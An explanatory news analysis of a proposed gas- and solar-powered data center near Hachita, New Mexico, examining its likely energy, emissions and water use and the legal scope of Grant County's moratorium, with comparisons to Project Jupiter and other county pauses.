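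By Santa Fe County's rule of thumb, 250 to 350 megawatts would power 250,000 to 350,000 homes. That is a tenth to a seventh of what Jupiter's fuel cells would generate. It is closer to the output of the 366-megawatt gas plant that, according to The Texas Tribune, El Paso Electric wants to build to power a Meta data center. That data center is a one-gigawatt project, so the size of a gas plant can be a poor guide to the size of the data center it serves. The Hachita data center could likewise draw much more than 350 megawatts if solar panels or the grid supplied the rest.

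Granite's other projects don't narrow this down much. It planned 1,000 megawatts of gas generation in Colorado, about three times what the notice implies for Hachita. In Platte County's *Planning & Zoning Application* (2026), Ian Marcus described the Wyoming project as a $26 billion investment with "multiple hundreds of megawatts" of energy generation and storage. The Platte County commissioners spent nearly four hours on the proposal in September before rezoning the land with four conditions. Commissioner Ian Jolovich said he still didn't understand significant aspects of the proposal, according to Meadows (2026) in *Platte County Commissioners Push Back, Then OK Industrial Zoning For Data Center*.

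One published comparison for Hachita looks wrong. Searchlight New Mexico reported that an hour's supply of gas, 2.3 million cubic feet, would power 900 homes for a year. That is about 2,600 cubic feet per home, but a typical home with gas service uses about 65,000 cubic feet a year, based on federal figures. At that rate, an hour's gas would supply about 35 homes for a year and a day's gas about 850, so the 900-home figure probably refers to a day's supply.

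The mistake overstates an hour's gas use by a factor of about 25. But a hurried reader could easily underestimate the project's total use by thinking the entire project would use no more gas than 900 homes. Grant County has fewer than 28,000 people, and if the generators ran all year at the notice's rate, they would burn about 20 billion cubic feet of gas, as much as 310,000 homes use in a year.

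### Carbon and other pollution

The comparison with cars is more accurate. Burning natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. At the rate given in the notice, the project would emit about 126 metric tons an hour, or 1.1 million metric tons in a year of continuous running. Divided among 282,600 cars, that is 3.9 metric tons each.

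The agency's usual figure for a typical car is about 4.6 metric tons a year, which would put the project's emissions at 1.3 million metric tons. The gap of about 17% between this and the notice's figure may have a simple explanation. American permits generally use short tons, which are about 10% lighter than metric tons, and confusing the two would account for more than half of the difference. The notice may also count other greenhouse gases or other equipment on the site.

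The two figures roughly match, which shows that the car comparison is for generators running at or near the full rate all year. If they ran half the time, the project would emit about as much as 140,000 cars. Because both figures come from the same notice, the match doesn't confirm how much the project would emit.

A comparison with Project Jupiter's emissions also suggests a plant of about the same size. In October 2025, when Project Jupiter's developers still planned 700 to 900 megawatts of gas turbines, slides published by the New Mexico Legislature listed emissions of about 3 to 4 million tons a year. The 2,462 megawatts of fuel cells planned later would emit 10 million tons a year, according to the news outlet Source NM. At either rate of emissions per megawatt, the 1.2 million short tons calculated for Hachita would correspond to 275 to 300 megawatts.

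Jupiter's emissions fell by nearly 30%, from more than 14 million tons, when the developers switched from turbines to fuel cells. Part of that drop came from a cut in planned capacity, from about 2,800 megawatts, and the saving per megawatt was closer to a fifth. Granite could expect a similar saving per megawatt at Hachita if it chose fuel cells over simple turbines. That would be useful, but running the generators less would reduce emissions much more.

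Drew Goretzka of the Environment Department told Searchlight New Mexico that the greenhouse gas emissions in the notice were "contrary to New Mexico's climate goals," though the department can't currently regulate them. That judgment is fair if the plant runs all year, but less obvious if it mostly stands idle.

Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to calculate from gas use because nearly all the carbon in the gas becomes carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides, fine particles and other pollutants that matter more to people living downwind depend heavily on the type of generator and how well it cleans its exhaust. A catalyst can remove most of the nitrogen oxides without changing how much gas the plant burns. The notice listed the pollutants, but their tonnages can't be calculated from the gas figure alone. Those tonnages are needed to test Allyson Siwik's concern about pollution traveling in dust storms,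 and the comparison with cars doesn't help.

### How often the generators would run

How much gas Granite's planned 714 megawatts of solar panels would save depends mainly on the size of the data center.

Large solar farms in sunny deserts average about 28% of their rated output over day and night. At that rate, 714 megawatts of panels would average 200 megawatts. If the gas generators can produce 300 megawatts and the data center draws a steady 300, the panels would supply two-thirds of its electricity over the year and the generators one-third. Carbon emissions would then be about a third of the notice's figure, and "supplemental" would be a reasonable word for the gas.

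Now suppose the data center draws 500 megawatts, with the same panels and generators. The panels would still average 200 megawatts, and the generators would have to supply the other 300, which is all they can produce. The project would then burn almost as much gas as the notice allows for. Most of its electricity would come from gas, though Granite could still call it a large solar-powered facility.

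Gas use would also depend on batteries, because the panels produce nothing at night. With no storage, a 300-megawatt data center would need gas for perhaps 14 hours a day. The 1,800 megawatt-hours of storage that Granite planned in Colorado would cover six of those hours, leaving eight on gas. On an average day, the panels would produce about enough surplus to charge the batteries. Cloudy weeks and short winter days would increase gas use.

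Granite's solar figure isn't enough to determine whether the project would burn almost as much gas as the notice allows for or two-thirds less without knowing the data center's demand and the size of the batteries.

### The estimate of 6,500 acre-feet

The project's water use is much harder to determine. Siwik estimated that the data center could use as much as 6,500 acre-feet from the Hachita Basin. Searchlight New Mexico reported the estimate but not its basis or the period it covers.

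The project's daily water use depends heavily on the period the 6,500 acre-feet covers. An acre-foot is about 325,851 gallons, so the total is about 2.1 billion gallons. If Siwik meant a yearly amount, which seems the natural reading, the project would use 5.8 million gallons a day. That is about 208 gallons for every resident of Grant County, and as much as 11 to 18 desert golf courses use, based on the golf course figures in Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026). Spread over the 40 years that Blake Marcus expected the Colorado project to last, the same total would be about 145,000 gallons a day.

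An estimate of the water needed for cooling helps test the yearly reading. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and evaporating a gallon of water carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 300-megawatt data center cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 2.8 million gallons a day. Its operators would also have to drain and replace some of the water to keep minerals from building up, which might bring the total to 3.5 million gallons a day. If the power plant had its own wet-cooled steam turbine, that could add another 1.5 to 2 million.

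This very water-intensive design would use a little over 5 million gallons a day, not far below Siwik's figure. So 6,500 acre-feet a year is physically possible, and "as much as" is the right wording for it. It is close to a worst case for a data center of this size, with evaporative cooling throughout and all equipment running at full power all year. A larger data center with the same design could use more. The figure is probably much too high as a forecast of what Granite would use in a desert, because a developer short of water has several ways to use less.

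### Why the design matters so much

Most of the difference comes from how a data center gets rid of its heat. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat away as vapor, so the data center has to keep replacing it. In dry cooling, fans blow air over pipes or radiators, as in a car, and little or no water escapes.

Developers often promise a "closed-loop" system, which recirculates the same water past the computers. The data center's water use also depends on how heat leaves that loop. Dry radiators need little water after the first fill, while a cooling tower evaporates water outside the loop, even though the loop itself stays closed. County officials would therefore need to ask how the loop is cooled to judge how much water the project would use.

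The one to three million gallons that Granite mentioned for its closed system in Colorado equal 3 to 9 acre-feet. Siwik's estimate for Hachita is at least 700 times larger. The two figures are for different places and possibly for different parts of the project, so both could be correct. But one would expect a gap this large between a dry design and a wet one.

Saving water this way takes more electricity, which is why the New Mexico Legislature's slides treat water and energy as a tradeoff. Dry cooling works less well in hot air, so the data center has to run more fans and chillers. Near Hachita, a dry system would need the most power on summer afternoons. Solar panels also produce a lot then, but the batteries or the gas would have to supply the power on hot evenings.

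The generators can need water too. A steam turbine must condense its steam, usually with a cooling tower or large fans. Simple gas turbines have no steam to cool, but some inject water to reduce nitrogen oxides. Fuel cells need very little water. Project Jupiter's developers switched from turbines to fuel cells after a report that the campus would need a million gallons a day, and Oracle now gives a total of about 11 million gallons, according to Michigan Public (2026).

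A promise about a data center's water use may leave out the power plant. At Project Jade, a data center planned in Wyoming, the computers would have a closed-loop cooling system, but the gas-fired power plant would draw its cooling water from separate wells on the site, according to New Project Media. Jade's county filings disclose this. If Granite gave Grant County a low figure for cooling its computers, the commissioners would still need to ask how much water the generators would use.

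Siwik is right to ask about the Hachita Basin before anyone drills, because even a reliable figure for the project's use wouldn't show how much water the basin can spare. That depends on how quickly rain and runoff refill it and how much existing users pump. If pumping exceeds the refill, water levels fall and neighboring wells may have to go deeper. A few acre-feet a year would be unlikely to affect anyone outside the immediate area, but 6,500 could be serious for ranches that depend on the same groundwater.

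### Documents that would settle the numbers

The air permit application would settle most questions about gas. It should give the number and type of generators, how much fuel each would burn, and the tonnage of each pollutant. Even the short public notices can be specific. One in the New Mexico Environment Department's files, for a power plant called West Microgrid near Santa Teresa, lists 34 gas turbines of 32.9 megawatts each. About eight of those turbines would burn the amount of gas listed in Site Layer 1's notice. The full applications are more detailed. One for a fuel cell plant gives the volume of the vessels that remove sulfur from the gas.

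The number of hours Granite requests may be the most informative part of its application. If it asks to run all its generators for 8,760 hours a year, as Jupiter's supplier did, the permit won't limit it to "supplemental" use. A lower limit on hours or fuel would make supplemental use a commitment that regulators could check. Residents could reasonably ask for such a limit now, and a developer that really expects to rely on solar power should be able to accept it fairly easily.

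An air permit application may not show how much electricity the data center itself would use. To find that out, the county would need an engineering plan with the expected hourly load in megawatts and the size of the batteries. Granite may not be able to provide a final plan until it has a customer, but it must have assumed some load when it chose 714 megawatts of solar panels.

The key document on water is a water budget, a table of how much the computers, generators and construction would each use in an average year and on the hottest day. An application to the Office of the State Engineer would show how much water the developer wanted and where it would come from. If Granite instead bought water from someone who already had a right to it, as it proposed to do in Colorado, the purchase contract would matter just as much.

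The basin needs its own study that measures water levels and tests how far nearby wells would drop under heavy pumping. The State Engineer's records of existing rights would show how much of the water other people can already claim. Without waiting for Granite, Siwik could clear up part of the uncertainty by publishing how the 6,500 acre-feet was calculated and whether it is a yearly amount.

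## What the county can and cannot stop

Grant County can probably keep a data center off private ranchland for a year. It doesn't decide on the air permit or the water rights, and it has much less power over the public parts of the Hurt ranch.

### The terms of the moratorium

According to Silver City Radio's outline, the proposed ordinance covers data centers and the infrastructure that directly supports them. The outline doesn't include a definition of a data center or any exceptions. The best guide to the rest is the Socorro County ordinance that Nancy Stephens used as a model, but the Grant County text may differ because commissioners often amend a borrowed ordinance before they pass it.

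Socorro County's ordinance bans data center developments and related infrastructure projects on unincorporated land for a year and starts work on an advisory committee, according to News From The States.

The word "prohibits" matters because many moratoriums only stop a county from processing applications. Box Elder County, Utah, stopped accepting applications for zone changes, land use, building permits and business licenses for data centers, FOX 13 reported. That stops developers who need those approvals. Socorro County has no zoning, so a developer there might need few county approvals, and refusing applications might have little effect. If Grant County copied Socorro's prohibition, its moratorium would apply to Granite Renewables whether or not the project needed a county permit.

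Other counties' moratoriums suggest checking Grant County's text for a reporting requirement and a size threshold. Santa Fe County directed its staff to report on progress at least twice during its moratorium, and a similar requirement in Grant County would let residents see whether the county was writing the rules. A size threshold could exempt an ordinary office's server room, but the Hachita project would be far above any such limit.

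The treatment of power plants matters more. Iron County (2026), in Utah, named data center power plants and solar power plants separately in its ordinance. Grant County's phrase about supporting infrastructure would very likely cover gas generators built to run a data center, but it is less certain to cover solar panels. Granite could propose its 714 megawatts of panels as an independent solar farm selling to the grid, then add the data center after the moratorium ends. The county would have to decide whether the farm "directly supports" a data center that nobody has yet applied to build.

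In New Mexico, a county ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the clerk records it, unless the commissioners declare an emergency, so the moratorium may have begun in late November 2026. If the year runs from that date, it would end in late November 2027. The commissioners could presumably extend it by passing another ordinance, even if this one has no extension clause.

An ordinance also gives the county more power than a resolution would, because the county can enforce it against a private company. Sierra County (2026) used a resolution to impose its moratorium on "the approval or support" of data centers, "to the extent permitted by law," wording that mainly restricts the county's own officials. The usual maximum fine for violating a county ordinance in New Mexico is only $300, so a developer spending billions would worry much more about a court order to stop building.

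### Which body decides what

New Mexico counties get their power from state statutes. Valencia County's *Ordinance 2022-03 Establishing Natural Resource Overlay Zone* (2022) cites the two main sources. Section 4-37-1 lets counties pass ordinances to protect the safety, health, prosperity and convenience of their residents. Sections 3-21-1 to 3-21-26 govern zoning, which counties can apply to unincorporated land.

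The county could base a moratorium on either power, but the zoning statutes set their own notice and hearing requirements. A developer might argue that a ban on one kind of land use amounts to zoning, and that the county skipped a required step. Grant County scheduled a public hearing before its vote, which should help it answer that argument.

State permit requirements don't by themselves take away the county's power over land. In *San Pedro Mining Corp. v. Board of County Commissioners* (1996), the New Mexico Court of Appeals held that Santa Fe County could regulate a mine's use of land even though the state had its own mining law. But in *SWEPI v. Mora County* (2015), a federal judge struck down a county's ban on oil and gas production, partly because state law allowed that production. Grant County's pause is much milder than that ban, and New Mexico has no comparable licensing law for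 data centers. The bill that Gentin and Bates describe could change this if it limits what counties may do.

The Office of the State Engineer handles water rights through a separate process. A company that wants new groundwater has to show that unappropriated water is available and that pumping it won't impair existing rights. The State Engineer also considers water conservation and the public welfare. A company that buys an existing right also needs approval to change how the water is used, for example from irrigation to industrial use.

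The county can take part in that process but can't control it. State law gives local governments standing to protest an application, so they can object formally and be heard. A private objector has to claim harm to a water right or show another substantial and specific effect, but the county doesn't. It could use the year to commission a study of the Hachita Basin, then submit the findings if Granite applied. The study may be more useful than a county rule on pumping, which a developer could challenge as an intrusion on the State Engineer's work.

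The county has no authority over the nearby El Paso Natural Gas pipeline, which crosses state lines and is regulated by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission can also override county land-use rules that it finds unreasonably restrictive when it approves the location of a power plant of 300 megawatts or more. But that power applies to plants that sell electricity to the public. Generators that supply only their owner's data center seem to fall outside it, so Granite probably couldn't use it to get around the moratorium.

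### The air permit

Site Layer 1 planned to apply for its air quality permit by October 1. It had not applied by September 9, and it is unclear whether it has since.

A county moratorium does not stop Granite from applying for state permits or the department from deciding on them. Granite could spend the year collecting state approvals and be ready to build when the moratorium ends. A permit granted during the moratorium would probably still be valid when it ends, because the department's rules generally let it cancel a permit only after two years without construction.

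James Kenney's demand for more outreach could delay the application but probably couldn't block it. Under New Mexico's Air Quality Control Act, the department can refuse a construction permit if the plant would break air quality rules or push pollution above the legal standards, but the law doesn't list poor relations with neighbors as a reason for refusal. If Site Layer 1 filed a complete application that met the standards, the department would have trouble rejecting it on the grounds that the developers had held too few meetings.

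Residents could ask for a hearing, as they did over Project Jupiter. The department agreed to hold one on Jupiter's permit after high public interest (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). At a hearing, opponents could question the company's pollution estimates and propose a limit on the generators' running hours. General objections to data centers would carry less weight.

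None of these bodies directly regulates carbon emissions. The department currently can't regulate greenhouse gases, its spokesperson told Searchlight New Mexico. State law sets targets for reducing them, but no single federal regulation governs them, according to *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026). A statewide target doesn't give officials a reason to refuse a particular plant's permit. The county could try to limit gas generation through its land-use rules, but if a rule targeted emissions directly, opponents could argue that air quality is the state's responsibility.

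### Private, state and federal land

County rules apply more fully to some parts of the Hurt ranch than others, so the county's control over the buildings could depend heavily on their exact location. Searchlight New Mexico reports the mix of land ownership across the ranch but not who owns the building site.

The moratorium applies in full on private land. A ranching family can use its own land for much more than cattle, but it has to follow the county's land-use ordinances like any other landowner.

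State land is harder for the county to regulate. In *City of Santa Fe v. Armijo* (1981), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that the city couldn't enforce its historic-district ordinance against the state without authority from the legislature. The same reasoning would protect the state from a county moratorium. Sierra County's commissioners accepted a version of this reasoning when they wrote in their resolution that they had "no regulatory authority" over development at Spaceport America, which a state agency runs on state trust land.

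It is less clear how far that immunity protects a private company that leases state land for its own business. After Sierra County's vote, the State Land Office was reviewing that county's moratorium and told reporters it would have to talk with county and spaceport leaders to determine how the moratorium affected a private data center proposal, according to News From The States. The state's own land managers did not have a ready answer, so Grant County can't assume that its moratorium covers trust land.

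A developer would gain little by moving to state land to escape the county's rules, because it would then need the state land commissioner's consent. A grazing lease on trust land doesn't allow a rancher to build a power plant there. The commissioner can refuse a project, as Stephanie Garcia Richard did with the spaceport project, but her second term ends at the close of 2026 and the next commissioner may take a different view.

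Federal agencies likewise decide what happens on federal land. A grazing permit wouldn't authorize a data center there either, so Granite would need separate permission, and the agency would normally have to review the environmental effects first. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed California to require an environmental permit for a mine in a national forest, but assumed without deciding that the state couldn't dictate the basic use of the land. The moratorium forbids a use outright, so Grant County would have a weak case for enforcing it on federal land.

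These boundaries matter more because of the solar panels. A data center building might fit easily on private land, but 714 megawatts of panels need thousands of acres. If Granite had to expand onto public land, it would need more approvals, and the county could still stop the part on private land during the moratorium.

### Whether the developer has a vested right

A developer can sometimes avoid a new rule by showing that it gained a right to build under the old ones. New Mexico's courts recognize this right only if officials approved the project and the developer then substantially changed its position in reliance on that approval. The clearest example is starting construction after receiving a permit.

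Filing an application does not entitle a developer to a decision under the rules in force at the time. The state's Court of Appeals held this in *Brazos Land v. Board of County Commissioners of Rio Arriba County* (1993), where a company had applied to subdivide land before the county changed its regulations.

Granite's position looks weaker than Brazos Land's. Granite told the Grant County commissioners in October that the project was still at the feasibility stage, and it had no county approval. It may have spent a good deal on studies and negotiations with the Hurt family, but developers take that risk when they spend money before getting approval. An air permit probably wouldn't change this, because the Environment Department would be approving the equipment's emissions, not the use of the land.

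If the county had waited, the company could also have gained protection by building first. Where no zoning applies, an owner may be able to build without the county's approval, and later land-use rules usually exempt existing uses. If Grant County's existing rules for the ranch are as limited as Socorro's, the county might have found it very hard to remove a finished data center through new rules. The county therefore had a good legal case for acting early, even though New Mexico law gives developers little protection for an application alone.

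Box Elder County's pause left out a project that was already under discussion, a huge data center and energy development called Stratos. Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County passes moratorium on future data centers* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted unanimously for a 180-day halt while Stratos was drawing fierce opposition. Stratos was left out because the county no longer controlled the land's use, not because its developers had a vested right. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), a state body, the Military Installation Development Authority, had taken over land-use authority for the project area.

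Box Elder's commissioners could therefore only write rules for the next project. They said the uproar over Stratos had helped them "identify gaps" in the county code, FOX 13 reported. Grant County acted while Granite's project was still at an early stage, and the county apparently still had authority over the project on private land. It had no obvious legal reason to exempt the company, and an exemption for pending projects would have defeated much of the purpose of the vote, so the final ordinance's wording on this point is worth checking carefully.

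### Whether a pause takes property

The other likely challenge would be under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts can treat a rule that restricts land severely enough as a "regulatory taking," and the government may then owe the owner compensation even though the owner keeps the land.

The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that a ban on all economic use was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which generally requires compensation when a regulation permanently removes all of a property's economic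 value.

The Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a court has to consider the whole property, including its future use. Land under a temporary ban still has value because the owner can expect to build on it later. Stevens also worried that an automatic duty to pay could make ordinary permit delays expensive and lead officials to rush their planning or give up moratoriums altogether. Landowners would meanwhile have a reason to build before the new plan was ready.

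Landowners can still challenge a moratorium under the decision. Courts judge each case using the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority also wrote that a moratorium lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism."

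The Hurt family would have a weak claim of economic harm. Their land is a working cattle ranch and can remain one during the moratorium. They may lose a year of income from a data center, and perhaps the whole deal if Granite leaves, but courts rarely treat the loss of a property's most profitable use as a taking.

Granite would have an even harder time, at least based on what it had disclosed by October. It would have to show that it held a property interest, such as a lease or an option to buy, and explain why a company with no county approval could reasonably expect to build immediately. Developers know that governments can change their rules before approving a project, and Granite had faced a moratorium in Logan County, Colorado, a year earlier.

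Whether the moratorium is a real pause or a ban aimed at one project is more open to dispute. It is temporary and applies to every data center developer, which favors the county. But Granite could point out that the commissioners acted only after learning of its project, and that many supporters wanted to stop the project for good. The county's best answer would be a record of real work on regulations. If it did little for a year and then extended the moratorium, the measure would be much easier to portray as a disguised ban.

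A hardship exception would reduce the risk further. The *Resolution 2026-25 Data Center Moratorium* (2026) of Loup County, Nebraska, lets an applicant seek relief by showing an undue and unique hardship that it did not create. The applicant must also show that its project wouldn't harm utility systems or undermine the county's planning. Few developers would meet those conditions, but a court may be more sympathetic to a county that was willing to consider exceptions. A developer that never asked for relief would also find it harder to argue that the county had given it no way to proceed.

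The threat of a lawsuit can deter a county even when it has a good legal case. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its pause two weeks after adopting it because a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the county's government, thought the checklist that replaced it had a stronger legal basis. Texas counties generally lack zoning power, so Hill County was more legally vulnerable than a New Mexico county would be. But $100 million is more than five times what Grant County's government collected in taxes in fiscal 2023, and commissioners might reasonably hesitate to accept even a small chance of losing that much.

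### The county's missing leverage

New Mexico counties can also influence a project by deciding whether to issue industrial revenue bonds for it, which can spare a company years of property taxes. The company usually arranges the money and repays the debt, but it needs the county's approval to get the tax benefit. Commissioners can therefore ask for payments, local hiring or limits on water use in return, and put those promises in a contract.

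Doña Ana County had that opportunity with Project Jupiter because the project's developers asked for bonds. The Hachita developer had made no such request by September, so Grant County couldn't slow the project by withholding an incentive or set conditions in an incentive agreement. This made the moratorium more important, since it was one of the few ways the commissioners could affect the developer's plans at that stage.

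The county may regain its leverage if the project goes ahead. A property tax exemption on an investment of several billion dollars would be worth a great deal, and whichever company bought the site from Granite might well want one. The commissioners could then insist on terms they might not get through ordinary land-use rules, such as a guaranteed annual payment. They would be in a better bargaining position if they decided what they wanted before the company asked.

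## What similar pauses have led to

The first three New Mexico counties to pause data centers did so in June and July 2026, so none of their moratoriums has yet run its full length. Two proposals in those counties have failed or stalled, though not because a county refused them, and one did so before its county's pause began. The state's biggest project, Project Jupiter, went ahead without a moratorium.

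### Project Jupiter

In September 2025, Doña Ana County's commissioners voted on $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Jupiter. State Rep. Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat from the county and a leading opponent of the project, told NPR that the public had known about it for less than a month. People at the meeting asked for at least one more month. By Lara Cadena's account, the developers answered that they would go elsewhere unless the commissioners voted yes that day. Four of the five commissioners voted yes, and people in the audience shouted "Recall!"

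Lara Cadena said in KSFR's *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session* that the bond application was still a draft with many pages missing. She asked some commissioners how they could vote without an environmental impact statement, and they said their lawyers had told them they didn't need one. This is an opponent's account, but some supporters also disliked the rush. Edward Ogaz, a chile grower who thinks Jupiter will be good for the county, called the way the county presented it "a fiasco."

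The developers pledged $360 million for schools and local infrastructure, $50 million for the local water utility and $12 million a year for the county budget, in place of property taxes that would have run into the billions. The $360 million and the annual payments may be the same money, since $12 million a year for 30 years comes to $360 million. Either way, it is a lot for a county where one in four children lives in poverty and 40 informal settlements need paved roads and sewers. Manny Sanchez, who chairs the commission, said the county had "never had that type of money."

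The payments look much smaller when compared with the investment, since $12 million a year is about 0.007% of $165 billion. At that rate, a $15 billion data center in Grant County would pay the county about $1.1 million a year. Counting all three pledges separately, and spreading the first two over 30 years, raises this to about $2.3 million. These figures may slightly understate Jupiter's rate because the developers may never spend the full $165 billion. Even so, a similar deal would be a bad one for Grant County.

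The water figures changed after the vote. The developers bought water rights from a sod farm with an allotment of 2,400 acre-feet a year, or about 2.1 million gallons a day. That would have covered even the million gallons a day that a newspaper reported for the original design. Oracle later gave a figure of about 11 million gallons in total, which the original design would have used in 11 days at the reported rate.

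Elizabeth Anderson, the State Engineer, said the project would take no water from farmers because it was only putting an existing water right to a new use. Colin Cox, an attorney for the Center for Biological Diversity, pointed out that the farm had not been using its whole allotment, so a data center that did would pump more than the farm had. The developers say they will stay below the farm's historic use, which should be easy if Oracle's figure is right. The Center for Biological Diversity has still sent the State Engineer a protest letter.

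Jupiter's developers therefore improved their design without a county moratorium. Lara Cadena connects the change to public outcry over the gas turbines, and the newspaper's report on water probably helped. But the commissioners had already approved the bonds, so they could no longer withhold their votes to get a firm limit on water use. They also never found out whether the developers would really have left over a month's delay.

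Opponents have challenged the county's approval in court. Lara Cadena says the state's ethics commission also sued Elevate New Mexico for not disclosing its donors. She accuses the group of spreading propaganda for the project. Construction has continued, and an Oracle official expected to switch on the computers by the end of 2026. A judge could still rule that the vote was flawed, but a finished campus would be very hard to undo.

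It is unclear how many local people the work employs. The companies promised the county a jobs report by July 31, but the county had not given reporters a copy when Searchlight New Mexico covered a legislative hearing in August. At the hearing, Lara Cadena said she had seen no New Mexico license plates in the site's parking lots. This is weak evidence that few local people work there, and the jobs report should be able to confirm or correct it.

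### Three county moratoriums

The table draws on reports by KANW and the Sierra County Citizen, and on Santa Fe County's own announcement.

| County | Adopted | Length | Scope | Trigger | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socorro | June 9, 2026 | One year | Data centers and related infrastructure on unincorporated land | Green Data's plan for 10,000 acres | County began forming an advisory committee; New Mexico Tech had halted the project the week before |
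| Santa Fe | June 30, 2026 | 18 months | Data centers above one megawatt; the draft said 100 | No pending project | Staff must develop rules and report at least twice |
| Sierra | July 21, 2026 | 18 months | Data centers of any size, on private land only | Green Data's plan for Spaceport America | State land commissioner rejected the Spaceport plan in September |

Socorro County adopted its moratorium the week after New Mexico Tech, the university that Green Data wanted as a partner, announced in early June that it was halting the project. The university's main reason was that it did not own enough contiguous land, according to KANW. Its president, Michael Jackson, remained open to other proposals from the company.

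Rep. Gabe Vasquez's office gives a different account, saying that the company pulled out in response to the congressman's "public leadership" and that the county then passed its moratorium. Vasquez did call for the pause, but the university announced the halt. Green Data's chief executive, Jason Bak, still came to the commission meeting the next week to defend the project, predicting $50 million a year in local economic impact, which suggests the company had not given up.

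The prospect of a moratorium may have influenced the university. Residents had been asking the commissioners for one since at least May 12, and they had packed the university's town hall meetings. But the plan lacked the 10,000 acres it called for, so it was in trouble regardless of public opinion.

Green Data might also have failed without any opposition. Bowling (2026), in *A Canadian developer's New Mexico data center pitch may be dying*, found that the company had never built a data center. A cryptocurrency mine that Bak had planned in Murphysboro, Illinois, and a plan for a data center on a former Motorola campus elsewhere in the state both came to nothing. Bak compared a developer's projects to planted seeds, only some of which grow. The comparison is reasonable, but it also means that a county can easily credit its moratorium with stopping a project that was never likely to happen.

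The clearest achievement of Socorro County's moratorium is the advisory committee, since the county had no zoning. Commission chair Joe Gonzales said the county wanted protections in place "whether it's Green Data or another company." The pause ends in June 2027, several months before Grant County's. Because Grant County borrowed Socorro's ordinance, its commissioners could sensibly look at the committee's recommendations too.

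Bak approached Spaceport America before going to Socorro, and spaceport officials introduced Bak to New Mexico Tech in 2024. At the Sierra County hearing, Alice Hutchins said Bak was trying to switch to the spaceport after Socorro had rejected the plan. Because Green Data was returning to an earlier prospect, this is poor evidence that a moratorium in one county pushes projects into the next.

Sierra County's moratorium could not stop the spaceport project because the spaceport is on state trust land. The project was also at an early stage. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal* that, according to a spokesperson in July, the spaceport had signed no lease, construction or development agreement with Green Data. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state land commissioner, rejected the proposal in September. Garcia Richard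 could have done so without any county vote, though the county commissioners' unanimous opposition to data centers may have helped.

Sierra County's original resolution would have sent letters of concern to state leaders, many of whom were about to leave office. Commissioner Sandy Jones argued that a moratorium would carry more weight with the legislature, which he expected to look at data centers "pretty hard." A county can reasonably use a moratorium to signal concern, even where it has little legal effect on the project that prompted it.

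Neither of Green Data's failures is very encouraging for opponents of the Hachita project. In Socorro the would-be host lacked the land, and at the spaceport the state refused permission to use the land. Granite has been talking for more than a year with the owner of a large private ranch. Garcia Richard's decision would be a useful precedent only if Granite needed some of the ranch's state land.

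Santa Fe County's pause is a better test of whether a moratorium produces rules, because the county had no project to stop. Its staff have until the end of 2027 to write the rules. Lowering the threshold from 100 megawatts to one closed a possible loophole. A developer might otherwise have avoided the moratorium by presenting each of the 75-megawatt warehouses that Blake Marcus described in Colorado as a separate project.

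### Raton, Hidalgo County and Silver City

On the night Socorro County adopted its moratorium, Raton's city commission postponed a vote on a moratorium of its own. The measure would have stopped the city from issuing business licenses or zoning approvals to data centers. But the city had a preliminary agreement with Atterix, the company that wanted to convert an old K-Mart, and staff had not yet checked how a moratorium would affect that agreement. Mark Honeyfield, the mayor pro tem, said the city appeared to be "doing a bait-and-switch in bad faith" and was exposing itself to liability, States Newsroom reported.

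Honeyfield also said the city had heard nothing about Atterix's feasibility study. A preliminary agreement to study a project probably gives a developer few rights, but it made the commissioners hesitate. Grant County had signed nothing with Granite, which made its vote simpler.

Hidalgo County, which chose regulations over a moratorium, is the only one of these New Mexico communities known to have finished its rules. One case doesn't prove that pauses slow counties down, especially since the three counties with moratoriums still have months left to finish theirs.

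Silver City was still discussing a moratorium in mid-October. A town measure would mainly prevent developers from avoiding the county's pause by building in town, though few would find enough room there for a project on Granite's scale.

### Extensions and bans in other states

A pause can also lead to a ban, as one eventually did in Groton, Connecticut, according to the AI Now Institute. Grand County, Utah, has been drafting either a ban or rules for small facilities, to have one ready before its pause expires. For a developer like Granite, there may be little difference, because rules that allow only small data centers would also exclude a project with hundreds of megawatts of generators.

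Larimer County, Colorado, extended its pause. An extension can mean that the work planned for the pause was harder than expected, or that nobody did much of it the first time. Either way, developers who planned around the first end date have to plan around a new one and have less reason to trust it, which is a real drawback of short moratoriums.

Places that adopt a moratorium usually already have strong local opposition, which could lead to a ban even without a pause, so Groton doesn't show that moratoriums cause bans. A pause gives opponents time to organize, but it also gives a developer time to answer questions and offer better terms. The pauses in Grand and Larimer counties hadn't ended, so they can't yet show which effect matters more.

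### The statewide moratorium planned for 2027

New Mexico's legislature could supersede all of these local efforts. On July 2, 2026, Democrats Lara Cadena, Reps. Angelica Rubio and Eleanor Chávez, and Sen. Carrie Hamblen announced a bill to halt new large-scale data centers across the state. The state would use the time to decide how to evaluate water use, energy demand, emissions, effects on electricity bills and benefits to communities, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*.

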